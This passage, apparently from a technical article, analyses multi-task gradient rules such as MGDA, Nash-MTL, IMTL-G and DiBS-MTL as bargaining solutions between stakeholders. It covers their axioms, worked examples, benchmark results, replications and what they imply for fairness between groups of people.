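Units matter as much as they did for averaging, but they have the opposite effect. Scaling up A's loss makes each real improvement for A count as a larger gain, so A needs less real improvement to match B. Unlike averaging, MGDA harms neither stakeholder at any scale.

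Each row is also a proportional solution, and the ratios of A's gain to B's range from 1:10 to 10:1. All of them satisfy strong monotonicity, so the developer still has to choose the ratio.

### The pull of short gradients

MGDA gave B six sevenths of the weight because B's gradient is short. A stakeholder with a short gradient gains little from any update of a given length, so its gain is usually the smallest, and to raise it MGDA must point the update mostly along that stakeholder's gradient. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (Ban and Ji, 2024) shows the effect over whole training runs on a toy problem with two tasks, one with a larger-scale loss. From five starting points, averaging favoured the task with the larger gradients, while max-min fairness, the paper's term for the principle behind MGDA, favoured the other.

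Ban and Ji describe max-min fairness as prioritizing the least fortunate task, the one that makes the least progress. But a stakeholder may make little progress because the model already serves it well. The gradient of a smooth loss shrinks towards zero near its minimum, so the most satisfied stakeholder can have the most influence. A badly served stakeholder can also have a small gradient if its loss is flat at the current parameters.

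Suppose B is almost satisfied and its gradient has shrunk from length 1 to 0.1, still at 120 degrees to A's. With a step of length 1, MGDA gives each stakeholder 0.09. A could gain 3.46 without harming B, but MGDA gives up nearly all of that for a small improvement to B.

### Smallest gain and highest loss

MGDA protects whoever would improve least in the current step, who is not necessarily the worst off. People often describe max-min rules as protecting the worst off, which better fits minimax training, which minimizes the highest loss. MaxMin-RLHF applies a similar idea to language models by maximizing the utility of the worst-served group.

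To see how much these goals can differ, suppose each stakeholder has an ideal setting of the parameters, and its loss is half the squared distance from that ideal. The length of its gradient then equals the distance. In the running example, A is 4 units from its ideal and B is 1 unit from its own. Their losses are 8 and 0.5, so A is worse off by any comparison of these losses.

With small steps, MGDA moves the parameters straight to the nearest point on the line between the two ideals and stops there. Minimax training first follows A's gradient alone, even though this harms B, and ends halfway between the ideals.

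| | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 0.50 |
| After MGDA | 7.71 | 0.21 |
| After minimax training | 2.63 | 2.63 |

MGDA lowers both losses by 0.29, so the gap between the stakeholders stays the same. Minimax training closes the gap and makes B's loss more than five times as high. Averaging also ends at the halfway point, because the two losses have the same curvature. In this example, averaging, the utilitarian rule, helps the worse-off stakeholder far more than MGDA does.

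Minimax training can sacrifice everybody else for a tiny improvement in one group's loss if that loss stays high whatever the developer does, for example because the group's members contradict one another. It also requires the developer to compare how well off the groups are, whereas MGDA requires only a comparison of improvements. Adding 10 to A's loss can change which loss is the highest, but it changes no gradient and so has no effect on MGDA.

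### Stalling at poor stationary points

If B's gradient shrinks all the way to zero, the hull contains the zero vector and MGDA stops, however much A still has to gain. Hu and Yu construct an example with one shared parameter, w₀, and one private parameter for each of three stakeholders. The losses are

w₀² + w₁², w₀² + w₂² and w₀² + w₃².

Every stakeholder's loss is lowest when all four parameters are zero. Suppose training reaches a point where w₀ and w₁ are zero while w₂ and w₃ are both 5. The first stakeholder has a loss of 0 and a gradient of zero, so MGDA gives it all the weight and stops. The other two keep losses of 25 each, which the developer could remove without affecting the first. Training on the average gradient would continue, because the sum of the gradients is not zero.

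The point is Pareto stationary, so the convergence theorem holds. The losses are convex but not strictly convex, because each is constant in the parameters it doesn't depend on.

Hu and Yu propose working out which losses depend on which parameters, then applying MGDA separately to suitable blocks of parameters. In the example, each private parameter then follows its own stakeholder's gradient, and the stakeholders bargain only over w₀. Hu and Yu tested the method on a linear model of Californian house prices, with four parties whose losses depended on different groups of features. In 18 of 20 runs, it improved on the point where MGDA had stopped. In an image-classification test, four clients each had a private network that fed into a shared one. The method reached lower losses than MGDA for three clients and about the same for the fourth.

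The remedy works only if the losses depend on different parameters. In random problems with 100 losses and 100 parameters, the method merged all the parameters into a single block once each loss depended on about 7% of them, which made it identical to ordinary MGDA. It would therefore not help a language model in which every group's loss depends on every parameter. Switching to a different rule may help more. Hu and colleagues note in their unified framework that UPGrad, which also avoids harming any stakeholder, can keep making progress at points where MGDA stalls.

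## Nash-MTL, which maximizes the product of gains

Averaging favours stakeholders with long gradients and MGDA favours those with short ones, so changing a loss's units changes the outcome under both rules. Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues based on Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, avoids this by maximizing the product of the gains. Multiplying A's loss by ten multiplies every possible product by ten, so the update with the largest product stays the same.

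In the running example, Nash-MTL gives A a gain of 2.00 and B a gain of 0.50:

| Rule | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3.88 | −0.28 | 3.61 | −1.08 |
| Nash-MTL | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| MGDA | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.57 |

Both earlier tables of rescaled losses contain the same pair of gains, in the row where the developer multiplies A's loss by 1/4. At that scale both gradients have length 1, and all three rules give the same result. Nash-MTL gives this result at every scale.

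Two harmed stakeholders would also have a positive product, so the rule considers only updates from which everybody gains.

### Nash's theorem

Nash's theorem covers bargaining problems in which the attainable set is convex, closed and bounded, and some outcome makes everyone better off than at the disagreement point. For these problems, exactly one rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it picks the outcome with the largest product of gains. Nash proved this for two players, and others later extended it to any number.

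In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Under the utilities Nash invented, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so a utilitarian would leave it with Bill, which would raise the total gain from 17 to 18. The gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product would fall to 56. Giving Jack the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter. The product depends on these proportional changes, so it is higher when Jack gets the ball.

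The proof first shows that there is a single best outcome. A largest product exists because the set of outcomes is closed and bounded. On a graph of the two gains, outcomes with the same product lie on a hyperbola. The straight line between any two of them runs above the curve, through outcomes with a larger product, so only one outcome can have the largest. *Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, gives this argument in general form.

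Next, rescale each player's utility so that the best outcome becomes (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. No attainable outcome now has gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, and write it as (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b > 0. Because the set is convex, we could move a small fraction t of the way towards it from (1, 1), and the product there would be

1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

For small t this is greater than 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the best outcome.

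The set therefore lies on one side of the line where the gains add up to 2. Nash encloses it in a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the line where the two gains are equal. If every outcome in the square were attainable, symmetry would require equal gains, and Pareto optimality would make them 1 each. The outcome (1, 1) is still available when the square is cut back to the original set, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose it again. Undoing the rescaling gives the outcome with the largest product of gains in the original problem.

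Gradient problems with two stakeholders don't need the square, because rescaling alone makes their ellipse symmetric. In the running example, halving A's gains and doubling B's gains moves the point (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) and turns the ellipse into x² + xy + y² ≤ 3.

With three or more stakeholders, Nash's proof needs the enclosing shape, but no set of gradients produces a square or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Kalai's proof faced the same objection, but Nash's can be repaired. After the rescaling, the line of equal gains is one of the ellipsoid's axes. We can keep that axis fixed and widen the ellipsoid in the directions perpendicular to it until its width in each matches the largest. The larger ellipsoid is symmetric, and it is the set of gains for gradients of equal length with equal angles between them, so it can replace Nash's square in the proof. A developer who accepts the four axioms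 only for gradient updates is therefore still committed to maximizing the product.

### From the product to an update

Maximizing a product of positive numbers is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Nash-MTL therefore looks for the update Δ, of length at most ε, that maximizes

Σ log(g_i·Δ).

Like any Pareto optimal rule, it uses the full length ε, so only the direction remains to be found.

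The slope of the objective with respect to Δ is Σ g_i/(g_i·Δ), which is the list of gradients, each divided by its stakeholder's gain. At the best update this slope must point along Δ itself. If it pointed even slightly to one side, turning the update that way would increase the objective without changing the length. So, for some positive number c,

Σ g_i/(g_i·Δ) = cΔ.

The update is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients, Δ = Σα_i·g_i, in which each weight is proportional to one divided by the stakeholder's gain. Since only the direction matters for now, we can set c to 1, so that α_i = 1/(g_i·Δ). Writing out the gain in terms of the weights gives one equation per stakeholder,

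Σ_j α_j(g_i·g_j) = 1/α_i,

or, for all of them at once, GᵀGα = 1/α, where 1/α means the list of reciprocals. An update that solves these equations has length √K for K stakeholders, and the developer rescales it to the length wanted.

For two stakeholders the solution is simple: add the two gradients after shrinking or stretching each to length 1. In the running example, the equations are

16α_A − 2α_B = 1/α_A and −2α_A + α_B = 1/α_B.

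They hold for α_A ≈ 0.35 and α_B ≈ 1.41. B's weight is four times A's, which cancels the difference in length between their gradients, so the update points halfway between the two, 60 degrees from each. A would gain 4 from an update along its own gradient, and B would gain 1. Each gains half of that here, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half.

Suppose again that B is almost satisfied and its gradient has shrunk to a length of 0.1. Under MGDA, both stakeholders gained 0.09. Under Nash-MTL, A still gains 2.00 and B gains 0.05, so B no longer determines nearly the whole step. But B still has as much influence over the direction as A. Training usually estimates gradients from small batches of examples, and close to a minimum these estimates may be mostly noise. Nash-MTL would then scale B's noisy estimate up to the same length as A's much clearer one.

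### How the weights respond to conflict

With more than two stakeholders, Nash-MTL does more than equalize lengths. The equation for stakeholder i can be split into its own part and everybody else's:

α_i|g_i|² + Σ_{j≠i} α_j(g_j·g_i) = 1/α_i.

The sum measures how much the others' weighted gradients help or hurt stakeholder i. If they hurt, the left-hand side falls and α_i has to rise to make the two sides equal again, whereas α_i can be smaller if they help.

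In one example, three stakeholders have gradients of length 1. The first two gradients are at right angles, and the third is at 120 degrees to both. Simply adding the gradients gives the first two stakeholders a gain of 0.50 each and the third no gain, because the first two gradients cancel the third's contribution. Nash-MTL gives the third stakeholder 28% more weight than each of the others, which makes the gains 0.35, 0.35 and 0.27. MGDA would give each stakeholder a gain of 0.32.

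There is another way to describe these weights, which shows how the rule is related to MGDA. They minimize

½|Σα_i·g_i|² − Σ log α_i,

since setting the slope of this expression to zero gives GᵀGα = 1/α. MGDA also looks for a short combination of the gradients, but it can set a stakeholder's weight to zero. Here the logarithm of a weight falls without limit as the weight approaches zero, so every stakeholder keeps some influence.

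### Solving for the weights

The expression above is convex, so a standard solver could find the weights directly, but Navon and colleagues start with an easier problem. Their algorithm first minimizes the sum of the terms g_i·Δ while keeping each of them at or above 1/α_i. Often this already satisfies the equations exactly. If not, the algorithm improves the answer by solving a series of further convex problems, up to 20 per training step. On a benchmark of indoor photographs, one round solved the equations in 91.5% of steps and 20 rounds in 93.5%. In the remaining 6.5%, the update was not quite the Nash solution, but the extra rounds made no significant difference to the trained model.

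Most of the training time goes to computing a separate gradient for each task. With eleven tasks, one pass through the training data took 6.8 minutes, compared with about half a minute for summing the losses. MGDA and PCGrad were slightly slower than Nash-MTL. Sener and Koltun's shortcut, which takes gradients at the output of the shared layers, made Nash-MTL about six times as fast but ruined its results. The bargaining solution depends only on the dot products between task gradients, and the shortcut's dot products can differ greatly from those of the full gradients.

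Recomputing the weights only once every 50 steps worked better and cut the time to 0.7 minutes, with a modest loss of quality. Between recomputations, though, the weights come from an earlier bargaining solution, so each step is no longer guaranteed to help every stakeholder.

### Convergence and independent gradients

Navon and colleagues proved that at least a subsequence of Nash-MTL's iterates converges to a Pareto stationary point. They assumed that the losses are smooth and bounded below, that the parameters stay bounded as the losses fall, and that the gradients are linearly independent except at Pareto stationary points.

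In the proof, the step size shrinks whenever any stakeholder's weight becomes large, which ensures that every loss falls at every step. The losses cannot fall forever, so the steps must shrink towards zero, which means that some weight grows without limit. Under the equations GᵀGα = 1/α, this can happen only if the gradients approach linear dependence. By assumption, they do so only near a Pareto stationary point. If the losses are also convex, the parameters converge to a Pareto optimal point.

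The independence assumption excludes identical gradients and any three gradients that lie in one plane, even if some update would help all three. This could be restrictive with groups of people, since two groups may want nearly the same thing. Navon and colleagues tracked the smallest singular value of GᵀG, which is zero when the gradients are dependent. It stayed fairly large on the indoor photographs but fell to about 10⁻⁸ in the test with eleven tasks. A value that small could mean training was close to a stationary point or some tasks had become nearly redundant. Murthy and colleagues consider it unclear how far realistic problems satisfy the assumption.

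Hu and colleagues show in their unified framework that convergence doesn't require it. Their proof covers any non-conflicting update that is a weighted average of the gradients, so Nash-MTL qualifies once its weights are rescaled to add up to 1. At its closest point in the first t steps, training is within a distance proportional to 1/√t of Pareto stationarity.

With this rescaling, steps get shorter as the conflict gets worse, as they do in MGDA. The official implementation of Nash-MTL uses a fixed step length of 1, so it keeps taking full steps near a stationary point and overshoots. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, this made training so unstable that they left the original version out of the comparison, while the rescaled version trained smoothly.

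### Proportional fairness

An outcome is proportionally fair if, for every attainable alternative, the percentage changes in the stakeholders' gains add up to zero or less. With u* as the chosen gains and u as any alternative, the condition is

Σ (u_i − u_i*)/u_i* ≤ 0.

The Nash solution has this property, which follows from the equation for its update, Σ g_i/(g_i·Δ) = cΔ. Taking the dot product of both sides with any update Δ′ gives Σ u_i/u_i* = cΔ·Δ′. Among updates of permitted length, the right-hand side is largest when Δ′ = Δ, where it equals K. The ratios for any alternative therefore sum to at most K, so the percentage changes sum to at most zero.

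In the running example, moving from Nash-MTL to averaging would raise A's gain by 94% and reduce B's by 155%. Moving to MGDA would reduce A's gain by 62% and raise B's by 51%. In both cases, the percentage changes add up to a negative number.

The idea is familiar from communication networks, where many connections share limited capacity. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that when connections adjust their own sending rates by the methods they analysed, the rates are stable around a proportionally fair allocation. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control* lists TCP Vegas, a method for controlling internet traffic, as corresponding to maximizing a sum of logarithms. Engineers often place this criterion in a family with one adjustable number, α (unrelated to the weights above). *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) explains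 that α = 1 gives proportional fairness and that the allocation approaches max-min fairness as α grows. Setting α = 0 maximizes the total.

For data rates, a percentage has a clear meaning because a rate of zero means the connection sends nothing. In training, the percentages refer to gains from a single step, so a stakeholder that gains 50% more from a step is not 50% better off, and its loss may hardly have changed.

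Proportional fairness can reduce total utility. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the reduction is at most 6.7% of the utilitarian total with two players, and the bound grows with the number of players. Such a bound makes sense only if utilities are scaled so that each player's best attainable outcome is worth the same. The running example isn't scaled this way, and Nash-MTL's total of 2.50 is 28% below 3.46, the largest total that harms nobody. If we rescale the losses to make the best attainable gains equal, the Nash solution also has the largest total. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the choice of units, even though that choice doesn't affect which update Nash-MTL selects.

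### The experiments of 2022

Navon and colleagues compared Nash-MTL with about ten other methods, mainly by the average drop in performance relative to separate models. A negative drop means that sharing helped.

The hardest test was QM9, the set of eleven molecular properties. The team trained on 110,000 molecules and averaged three runs. The drop was 62.0% for Nash-MTL, 120.5% for MGDA and 177.6% for averaging. Another baseline minimized the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which ignores conflicts between gradients but gives a result that doesn't depend on the units of the losses. Its drop was 77.8%, so removing the dependence on units achieved about 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over averaging, and bargaining over conflicts can account for at most the other 14%.

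The results behind these averages differ widely between properties. Under Nash-MTL, the error for the spatial extent of a molecule's electrons was nearly five times as large as with a separate model, which accounts for more than half of the average drop. Errors for the other ten properties rose by 12% to 52%. The logarithmic baseline had a similar overall score but a different pattern of errors. Its error for electronic extent was only about twice that of a separate model, but its error for the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread, was more than four times as large.

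On NYUv2, a set of 1,449 indoor photographs, a network had to label objects, estimate distances and identify which way surfaces face. Nash-MTL scored −4.04%, where a negative score means that the shared model did better on average than separate models. Averaging scored 5.59% and MGDA 1.38%. MGDA did well on surface directions, the task with the smallest gradients, and poorly on labelling objects. With Nash-MTL, the network was better than separate models at labelling objects and estimating distances, but slightly worse at surface directions.

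On Meta-World MT10, the test with ten robot skills, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as ten separately trained models (90%). CAGrad reached 83% and plain shared training 49%. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps reduced Nash-MTL's success rate to 87% but made training about five times as fast.

### Reruns that failed and succeeded

Murthy and colleagues repeated these tests for a paper on a competing method, using the training settings from the papers that introduced each rule. The table compares their results with the original ones.

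| Benchmark | Nash-MTL, 2022 | Averaging, 2022 | Nash-MTL, 2026 | Averaging, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, average drop | 62.0% | 177.6% | 165.1% | 167.2% |
| NYUv2, average drop | −4.0% | 5.6% | −4.0% | 3.1% |
| Cityscapes, average drop | 6.8% | 22.6% | 25.3% | 87.6% |
| MT10, success rate | 91% | 49% | 97% | 85% |

On QM9, Nash-MTL's advantage disappeared, and its errors were within a few percent of averaging's on every property. The solver may have failed and left the weights nearly equal, but this is a guess, because Murthy and colleagues don't explain the difference. The near-dependence of the gradients on QM9 would make such a failure more likely. Whatever the cause, a developer can't count on the published method to reproduce the 62.0% result.

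The NYUv2 result replicated almost exactly. On Cityscapes, where the network labels objects and estimates distances, Nash-MTL and plain averaging both did much worse than in 2022, though Nash-MTL still did much better than averaging. The drop for plain averaging almost quadrupled, so the solver can't be the only difference. Murthy and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data and Navon and colleagues for 200, but it isn't clear that this explains the worse results.

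On MT10, Nash-MTL did better than before, but averaging improved more, which cut Nash-MTL's lead from 42 percentage points to 12. Two other specialized rules reached 95%. Both teams reported the best success rate reached during training, which makes every method look better. Murthy and colleagues also found that the standard code could give different results from the same random seed because it didn't seed the robot's first exploratory actions. When they distorted the rewards for one skill, training with Nash-MTL became too unstable to finish.

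### What the benchmarks say about fairness between people

The benchmark scores are averages of percentage changes, so they don't depend on the tasks' units. This makes sense when one error is an angle and another is a distance, but it favors rules that also ignore units. If the developer cared about total error in some common unit, averaging would be the natural choice.

When the tasks are predicting properties of molecules, the length of a gradient has little moral significance. One property has a longer gradient than another because of how chemists measure it or how hard it is to learn. With people, a long gradient may reflect a strong preference or a badly served group, and Nash-MTL discards that information along with the arbitrary units. Even if its 2022 success on QM9 had been repeated, it would show only that discarding gradient lengths is useful when they are mostly arbitrary.

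The scores also use a different reference point from Nash-MTL. They compare a shared model with separate ones, while Nash-MTL divides the gains relative to the current parameters. A rule can therefore help every task at every step and still leave one far worse off than if it had been trained alone, as happened to electronic extent. A poor prediction of electronic extent wrongs nobody, but if a religious minority's error rate rose fivefold so that ten other groups could share its model, a good average across the eleven groups would be a weak justification.

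Hu and colleagues' test on census data comes closer to fairness between people. Their network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One objective was accuracy, and the other two were gaps between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as gender. The gaps were the differences in how often the model recognized high earners and how often it mistook other people for high earners.

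The rescaled version of Nash-MTL reached an accuracy of 76.2%, with gaps of 59.0 and 7.1 percentage points on the two measures of equality. MGDA was slightly worse on all three measures, at 75.7%, 61.0 and 7.6. Both did worse than a rule that takes the average gradient and removes only what conflicts with the objectives, which reached 79.0%, 54.0 and 6.2. Even in this experiment, the players were accuracy and the two measures of equality. Neither group had a loss of its own, so the update never had to divide gains between the groups.

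## IMTL-G and DiBS-MTL, which ignore gradient length

For two stakeholders, Nash-MTL amounts to rescaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them, but for more than two it has to solve a set of equations at every step. IMTL-G and DiBS-MTL also use gradients of length 1, or unit gradients, but in simpler ways. IMTL-G finds an update that gives the same gain on every unit gradient, and the simplest form of DiBS-MTL adds the unit gradients.

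### Equal shares of the best attainable gain

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Impartial Multi-Task Learning*, wanted all tasks to progress at the same speed. Their rule, IMTL-G, chooses weights α_i that add up to 1 and make the update Δ = Σα_i·g_i satisfy

Δ·g_1/|g_1| = … = Δ·g_K/|g_K|.

The update therefore makes the same angle with every gradient. In the running example this angle is 60 degrees, so A gains 2.00 and B gains 0.50, as under Nash-MTL. The two rules give the same direction for any two stakeholders because the sum of two unit gradients bisects the angle between them.

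IMTL-G's weights are easy to compute because they come from a linear system. GᵀGα is the list of gains, so IMTL-G solves GᵀGα = n, where n is the list of gradient lengths, and divides the resulting weights by their sum. Nash-MTL needs an iterative solver because its equations have 1/α on the right-hand side instead of n.

IMTL-G's condition is also the one that defines the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which every stakeholder gets the same share of its best attainable gain. If stakeholder i could choose any update of length ε, it would choose one along its own gradient and gain ε|g_i|. Its share of this from another update Δ is

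g_i·Δ/(ε|g_i|),

which for a full-length update is the cosine of the angle between Δ and g_i. Equal gains on unit gradients are therefore equal shares. In the running example, each share is one half.

Liu and colleagues tested IMTL-G on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with three tasks: labelling every pixel, separating individual objects and estimating depth. They then multiplied the labelling loss by ten and trained again.

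| Method | Labelling score (higher is better) | Object error | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 76.7 | 21.6 | 4.18 |
| Averaging | 59.0 | 18.1 | 3.51 |
| MGDA | 76.6 | 53.1 | 6.64 |
| MGDA, labelling loss × 10 | 72.4 | 29.4 | 3.34 |
| IMTL-G | 76.5 | 16.6 | 3.00 |
| IMTL-G, labelling loss × 10 | 76.1 | 17.5 | 3.02 |

Changing the units nearly halved MGDA's object error but barely affected IMTL-G. Even IMTL-G should change somewhat, because the layers that serve only the labelling task are still trained on the enlarged loss.

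### When equality hurts everyone

Insisting on equal shares can be wasteful when there are three stakeholders. Suppose P, Q and R have gradients of length 1. P's gradient points east on a sheet of paper, Q's points north, and R's points north-east but tilts 8 degrees up out of the paper. The cosine is 0 between P's and Q's gradients, and 0.7 between R's gradient and each of the others.

These stakeholders hardly disagree. An update that points north-east along the paper gives P and Q 0.707 each and R 0.990. IMTL-G doesn't allow this update because R gains more than the others. To bring R down to their level, the rule uses the tilt and points the update 63 degrees below the paper. Everybody then gains 0.316. The weights are 1.5 for P, 1.5 for Q and −2 for R, so the rule subtracts R's gradient even though R wants nearly the same thing as the others.

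Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can also reverse the update. This happens when R's gradient is shorter than two thirds, because the weights that solve GᵀGα = n then have a negative sum, and dividing by it flips their signs. When R's gradient has length one half, each of the three stakeholders loses 0.316 of its best attainable gain. Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which IMTL-G's update conflicts with all three gradients, and note that rescaling the gradients to length 1 beforehand prevents this.

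Liu and colleagues prove that IMTL-G is scale-invariant, meaning that rescaling the losses only multiplies the update by a constant. The proof allows this constant to be negative. They did not constrain the weights to be positive, but report that the weights stayed positive throughout training on Cityscapes.

*A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) uses a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that avoids such waste. It picks the Pareto optimal outcome that maximizes the smallest share. When equal shares are Pareto optimal, this gives the same result as the original solution. Otherwise, some stakeholders get more than the minimum. For gradient updates, this version is MGDA applied to unit gradients, because a stakeholder's share is the gain on its unit gradient. In the example, it gives R a weight of zero and points the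 update north-east.

The next table compares this repair with other rules. In the right-hand column, R's gradient is at 120 degrees to both of the others, as in the earlier Nash-MTL example.

| Rule | Shares of P, Q and R when R largely agrees | Shares of P, Q and R when R opposes both |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal shares | 0.316, 0.316, 0.316 | 0.316, 0.316, 0.316 |
| Largest smallest share | 0.707, 0.707, 0.990 | 0.316, 0.316, 0.316 |
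| Largest product (Nash-MTL) | 0.706, 0.706, 0.996 | 0.346, 0.346, 0.270 |
| Largest sum of shares | 0.706, 0.706, 0.997 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.000 |

The bottom three rows are MGDA, Nash-MTL and averaging, all applied to unit gradients. Ignoring gradient length therefore doesn't settle which rule to use. When R largely agrees with the others, the choice among these three hardly matters, but when R opposes them, the choice determines whether R gains anything.

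IMTL-G implicitly includes updates that would harm other stakeholders when defining each stakeholder's best attainable gain. If we count only updates that harm no one, the best gains in the right-hand example are 0.82 each for P and Q and 0.71 for R. Giving each stakeholder the same fraction of its best gain then yields 0.33 each for P and Q and 0.29 for R.

### The 1975 axioms and Roth's impossibility

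For two players, Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only their solution satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. To see why, rescale the utilities so that each player's best attainable gain is 1, and let (t, t) be the best outcome with equal gains. If players can throw utility away, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are attainable, and the figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (t, t) and (0, 1) fits inside the attainable set. This figure is symmetric, so any rule with these four properties must choose (t, t) in it. The full set is larger but has the same best gains, so individual monotonicity guarantees each player at least t there too. Only (t, t) gives both players that much.

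Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that for three or more players no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and individual monotonicity together. Suppose, for example, that P, Q and R can reach the outcomes (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and any weighted average of them. Each player's best gain is 1, and every Pareto optimal outcome gives R the full 1. Now add the outcome (1, 1, 0). The enlarged set is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must give everyone 2/3. Individual monotonicity forbids this drop in R's gain, because more outcomes are available and each player's best gain is still 1.

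Neither of these sets is an ellipsoid, so the example cannot arise from gradients. The impossibility does not apply to gradient updates at all if best gains are taken over all updates of the permitted length, as in IMTL-G. In that case, the only way to enlarge an ellipsoid of gains without changing the best gain of anyone but stakeholder i is to add parameters that affect only i's loss. These parameters make g_i longer but leave its dot products with the other gradients unchanged.

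Nash-MTL's weights minimize ½|Σα_i·g_i|² − Σ log α_i. A longer g_i adds a positive multiple of α_i² to this expression, which moves the minimum to a smaller α_i. Stakeholder i's gain is inversely proportional to α_i, so it rises. Nash-MTL therefore satisfies individual monotonicity for gradient updates, in addition to Nash's four axioms. For a single training step, individual monotonicity gives no reason to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

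### DiBS, which adds distances

Gupta and colleagues consider a mediator who knows which direction each party would like to move in but not how strongly it cares. Their Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) also uses each party's ideal point. With stakeholders as the parties and model parameters as the point to be agreed, let θ_i* be the parameters at which stakeholder i's loss is lowest. DiBS repeatedly moves the parameters by −Δ, where

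Δ = η·Σ|θ − θ_i*|·g_i/|g_i|

and η is a step size. Each unit gradient thus gets a weight equal to the distance between the current parameters and that stakeholder's ideal.

Suppose again that every loss is half the squared distance from the stakeholder's ideal, so the gradient's length equals that distance. Multiplying the unit gradient by the distance then restores the original gradient, and DiBS follows the same path as averaging. In the running example, the first small step harms B and the run ends halfway between the two ideals. DiBS would still follow this path if somebody squared A's loss or took its exponential, whereas averaging would follow a different one.

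For two stakeholders, DiBS can stop only where the unit gradients are opposite and both ideals are equally far away, so it searches for an efficient compromise at equal distance from each. Gupta and colleagues prove that DiBS converges to Pareto stationary points if the losses are smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere). DiBS also satisfies symmetry and, if it has only one possible stopping point, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

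DiBS doesn't need numerical utilities. The mediator can estimate a party's preferred direction by repeatedly asking whether it prefers a slightly different proposal to the current one. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with ten investors who had to agree on a shared portfolio of up to 50 stocks. Accurate estimates took more questions as the number of stocks grew. A model with a billion parameters would require far too many questions, so a developer would still compute gradients from loss functions.

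### Shapley's theorem and increasing transformations

A scale-invariant method is unaffected by multiplying a loss by a positive constant. DiBS is also unaffected by any other strictly increasing transformation of a loss, such as squaring a positive loss. Such a transformation can change the gradient's length, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction or the ideal parameters.

Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargains over the final losses lack this property. In the earlier example, with losses x² and (x − 1)² and a disagreement point where each loss is 1, both solutions are at x = 0.5. If we replace x² with x⁴, the first stakeholder still prefers smaller values of x, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. DiBS stays at 0.5. Gupta and colleagues use this example to show why no method that uses only gradient directions can find either classical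 solution in every problem.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, for two players, no efficient and symmetric rule that depends only on utilities can have this kind of invariance. Suppose two people divide a cake, each person's utility is the fraction they receive, and they may throw some away. The attainable utilities form a triangle, and symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (½, ½). Now transform the first person's utility from x to x² and the second person's from y to 1 − (1 − y)². Both transformations are increasing, and together they map the triangle onto itself, so the rule must choose (½, ½) again. But invariance requires it to choose the same division of the cake as before, which now has utilities (¼, ¾).

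This theorem does not apply to DiBS because DiBS depends on more than utilities. Two problems with the same set of attainable losses can have different distances in parameter space, so DiBS can give them different solutions.

This makes the outcome depend on how the developer writes down the parameters. In the example with one parameter, suppose the developer stores y = x² instead of x. The ideals are still at 0 and 1, so DiBS settles at y = 0.5, which is x ≈ 0.71. The available models and everybody's preferences are the same, but the compromise has moved towards the second stakeholder. Binois and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that replaces the objectives' values with ranks. Using ranks makes the solution less sensitive to rescaled objectives but dependent on the parameterization.

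For neural networks, distance in parameter space is a poor measure of how dissatisfied a stakeholder is, because very different parameters can produce the same outputs. Two stakeholders' ideal parameters might be far apart even though the corresponding models behave almost identically.

### DiBS-MTL, the version for training

A developer who trains a large network doesn't know each stakeholder's ideal parameters, so Murthy and colleagues apply DiBS to one update at a time. In their method, DiBS-MTL, a stakeholder's ideal is its best update within a small ball of radius ε, and this update lies along the stakeholder's own gradient.

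At the centre of the ball, every stakeholder is at distance ε from its ideal update. All the weights are equal, so the first step of the bargain is along

Σg_i/|g_i|,

the plain sum of the unit gradients. The multi-step version continues inside the ball. A stakeholder that has gained little so far is further from its ideal update and gets more weight in the next step. The one-step version stops after the first step, before any differences in distance can arise.

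One-step DiBS-MTL therefore drops the feature that distinguished DiBS from a simpler rule. Gupta and colleagues had considered this sum and rejected it as potentially unfair, because when two stakeholders have opposite gradients, the parameters stay wherever training starts. Murthy and colleagues prove that a subsequence of DiBS iterates converges to a Pareto stationary point, without assuming that the losses are convex or that the gradients are independent. But the proof covers only DiBS with fixed ideal parameters, not the one-step version.

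The sum of unit gradients is the bottom row of the table for P, Q and R. It maximizes the total of the stakeholders' shares, so it is still a utilitarian rule, with each stakeholder's best attainable gain counted as 1. It can harm a stakeholder, as it harms R when P and Q have identical gradients and R's is more than 120 degrees away from them.

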